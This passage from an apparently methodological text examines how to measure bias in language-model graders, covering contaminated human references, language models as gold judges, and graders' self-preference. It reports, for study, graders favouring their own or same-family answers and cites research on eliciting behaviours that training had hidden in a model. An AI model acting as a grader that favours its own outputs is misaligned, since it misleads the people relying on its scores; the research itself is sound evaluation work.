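Developers train many language models on people's ratings of answers. If those people overvalue long answers, the model can learn to do the same. An audit that compares the model's scores with those of similar people will then show no gap.

There is little evidence on the size of this effect. Sunkavalli tested for a related problem, memorisation, by giving the graders the first 150 words of essays from both collections and asking for the rest. None of the 22 combinations of grader and collection showed signs of it. The test is weak, as Sunkavalli acknowledges, and it covers only the essays' text, not preferences the graders may have learned from other people's ratings.

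In the audit's main result, the LLM graders scored essays up to 189 points below the websites' scores, so training on human ratings had not given them the websites' standard. Shared training can hide a gap between graders and people, but it is unlikely to have caused one that large. It could still have given the graders the same preferences as people for particular essay features, which an average difference would not reveal.

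#### Annotators who use language models

Annotators may also consult a language model without telling anyone. The effect on their labels should resemble the one in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, except that the auditor doesn't know which labels are affected. Some of the problem would remain even if annotators used a different model from the one under audit, because language models share many errors. Morabito and colleagues guarded against automated participants in their main study with hidden buttons that only software would press and hidden keywords that they later looked for in the conversations. These checks would probably miss a person who describes an item to a chatbot and copies its opinion.

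Some researchers disclose that their raters include language models, which at least lets readers see the effect. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) compared two methods for making a language model describe a behaviour that its training had hidden. An LLM grader counted how often each method produced a confident description of the wrong behaviour. Six raters then checked a sample of its verdicts: one author, three volunteers, and the models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol. All six worked without seeing the grader's verdicts.

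| Source of the verdicts | Wrong descriptions, existing method | Wrong descriptions, new method |
|---|---|---|
| LLM grader | 59% | 29% |
| The two language models | 60% | 37% |
| The three volunteers | 51% | 40% |
| All six raters | 59% | 35% |

Every group found fewer wrong descriptions with the new method, so the ranking of the methods seems secure. The grader's bias is less clear, because it overstated the existing method's failures by eight points compared with the volunteers but understated them by one point compared with the two language models. An auditor who used only the language models would have concluded that the grader was almost exactly right about that method.

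The grader agreed more with the author (kappa 0.61) than with the majority of the volunteers (0.31) on the simpler question of whether a description matched the hidden behaviour. The author may have understood the task better, or the author and the grader may have shared assumptions about what counts as a match that the volunteers did not hold. The figures for the volunteers are also less certain because they rated only part of the sample. Kutsyk and Zieliński report the results for each group separately, so readers can see how much the choice of reference matters.

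### Language models as the gold standard for self-preference

A grader that scores its own answers highly may be biased or may simply write good answers. To separate the two, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each grader's verdicts with "gold judgments" by three other language models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen, if anything, underrated its own answers, although a comparison with Llama's verdicts alone would have suggested a slight bias in their favor.

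As with any reference, the gold judges' own bias affects the result. Suppose people would choose a grader's own answers 50% of the time, the gold judges 54% and the grader itself 56%. The grader's self-preference is six points, but it appears to be only two when measured against the gold judges. Chen and colleagues assume that the gold judges' biases are small or cancel out. They chose gold judges from different model families from the graders they tested, but the two groups may still share preferences.

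They also compared the gold judges with people on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The gold judges preferred the larger model's answers 66% of the time and people did 63% of the time, but they agreed on only 74 pairs. With that many disagreements, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points. The check therefore supports the finding that the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B favoured its own answers by 41.7 points, but not the 2.1 points found for Qwen2.5-14B, which a slight bias in the gold judges could produce or hide.

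Auditors can also measure bias without a gold standard by comparing scores for equivalent work under different labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten language models judged sets of story constraints that various models had chosen from a common pool. The design deliberately removed any writing style that a grader might recognise or prefer. When the graders didn't know which model had chosen a set, self-preference disappeared, and a small effect in the opposite direction remained after adjusting for quality and severity. Graders scored a set higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had chosen it. Because the sets had no writing style, this comparison may not capture a preference for a familiar one.

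Human scores can help show whether an LLM grader favours certain models, even when the human raters' severity is unknown. In the study by Morabito and colleagues, GPT-5 scored products made with GPT models 0.33 points higher than people did on a five-point scale, and products made with Claude models 0.15 points higher. If the people were equally severe towards both, their severity doesn't affect the 0.18-point difference between these two gaps. That difference suggests a bias towards GPT models, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

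### Whether human scores define the standard

Lee and colleagues define a right answer as one that people judge to be right. Under this definition, human scores have no bias, and a grader that departs from them is too severe or too lenient. The definition makes sense when the goal is to predict what people will prefer, or when the scorers have the authority to set the standard, as a principal examiner may.

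The definition has to specify which people. The author and the volunteers in Kutsyk and Zieliński's study would define different standards, and so would two groups of raters who barely agree about what makes an acronym funny. People can also be wrong about some questions, such as whether a software package exists. In these cases human raters are better seen as another panel with its own severity.

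Sunkavalli's results could mean that the LLM graders were harsh or that the human scores were generous. Eleven of the twelve graders were harsher than the Brazilian websites, but websites that mark practice essays might be generous to encourage students. The English essays make this explanation less convincing, because all eleven graders were also harsher than trained raters who had no customers to encourage.

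The trained raters could still be more lenient than the rubric. Raters often learn what a 4 looks like from sample essays, which may set a lower standard than the rubric's wording. A language model that sees only the wording may apply it more literally. The LLM graders are too harsh if a 4 means what the raters learned, but the raters may be too lenient if it means what the rubric says. We cannot tell from the scores which meaning is right.

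A school that replaces its raters with an LLM grader often doesn't need to settle whether the raters were too generous. Calibrating the grader to their scores keeps the average standard close to last year's either way. The school would need evidence independent of both the raters and the grader, such as essays written to contain a known number of faults, before it could claim that the raters had been too generous.
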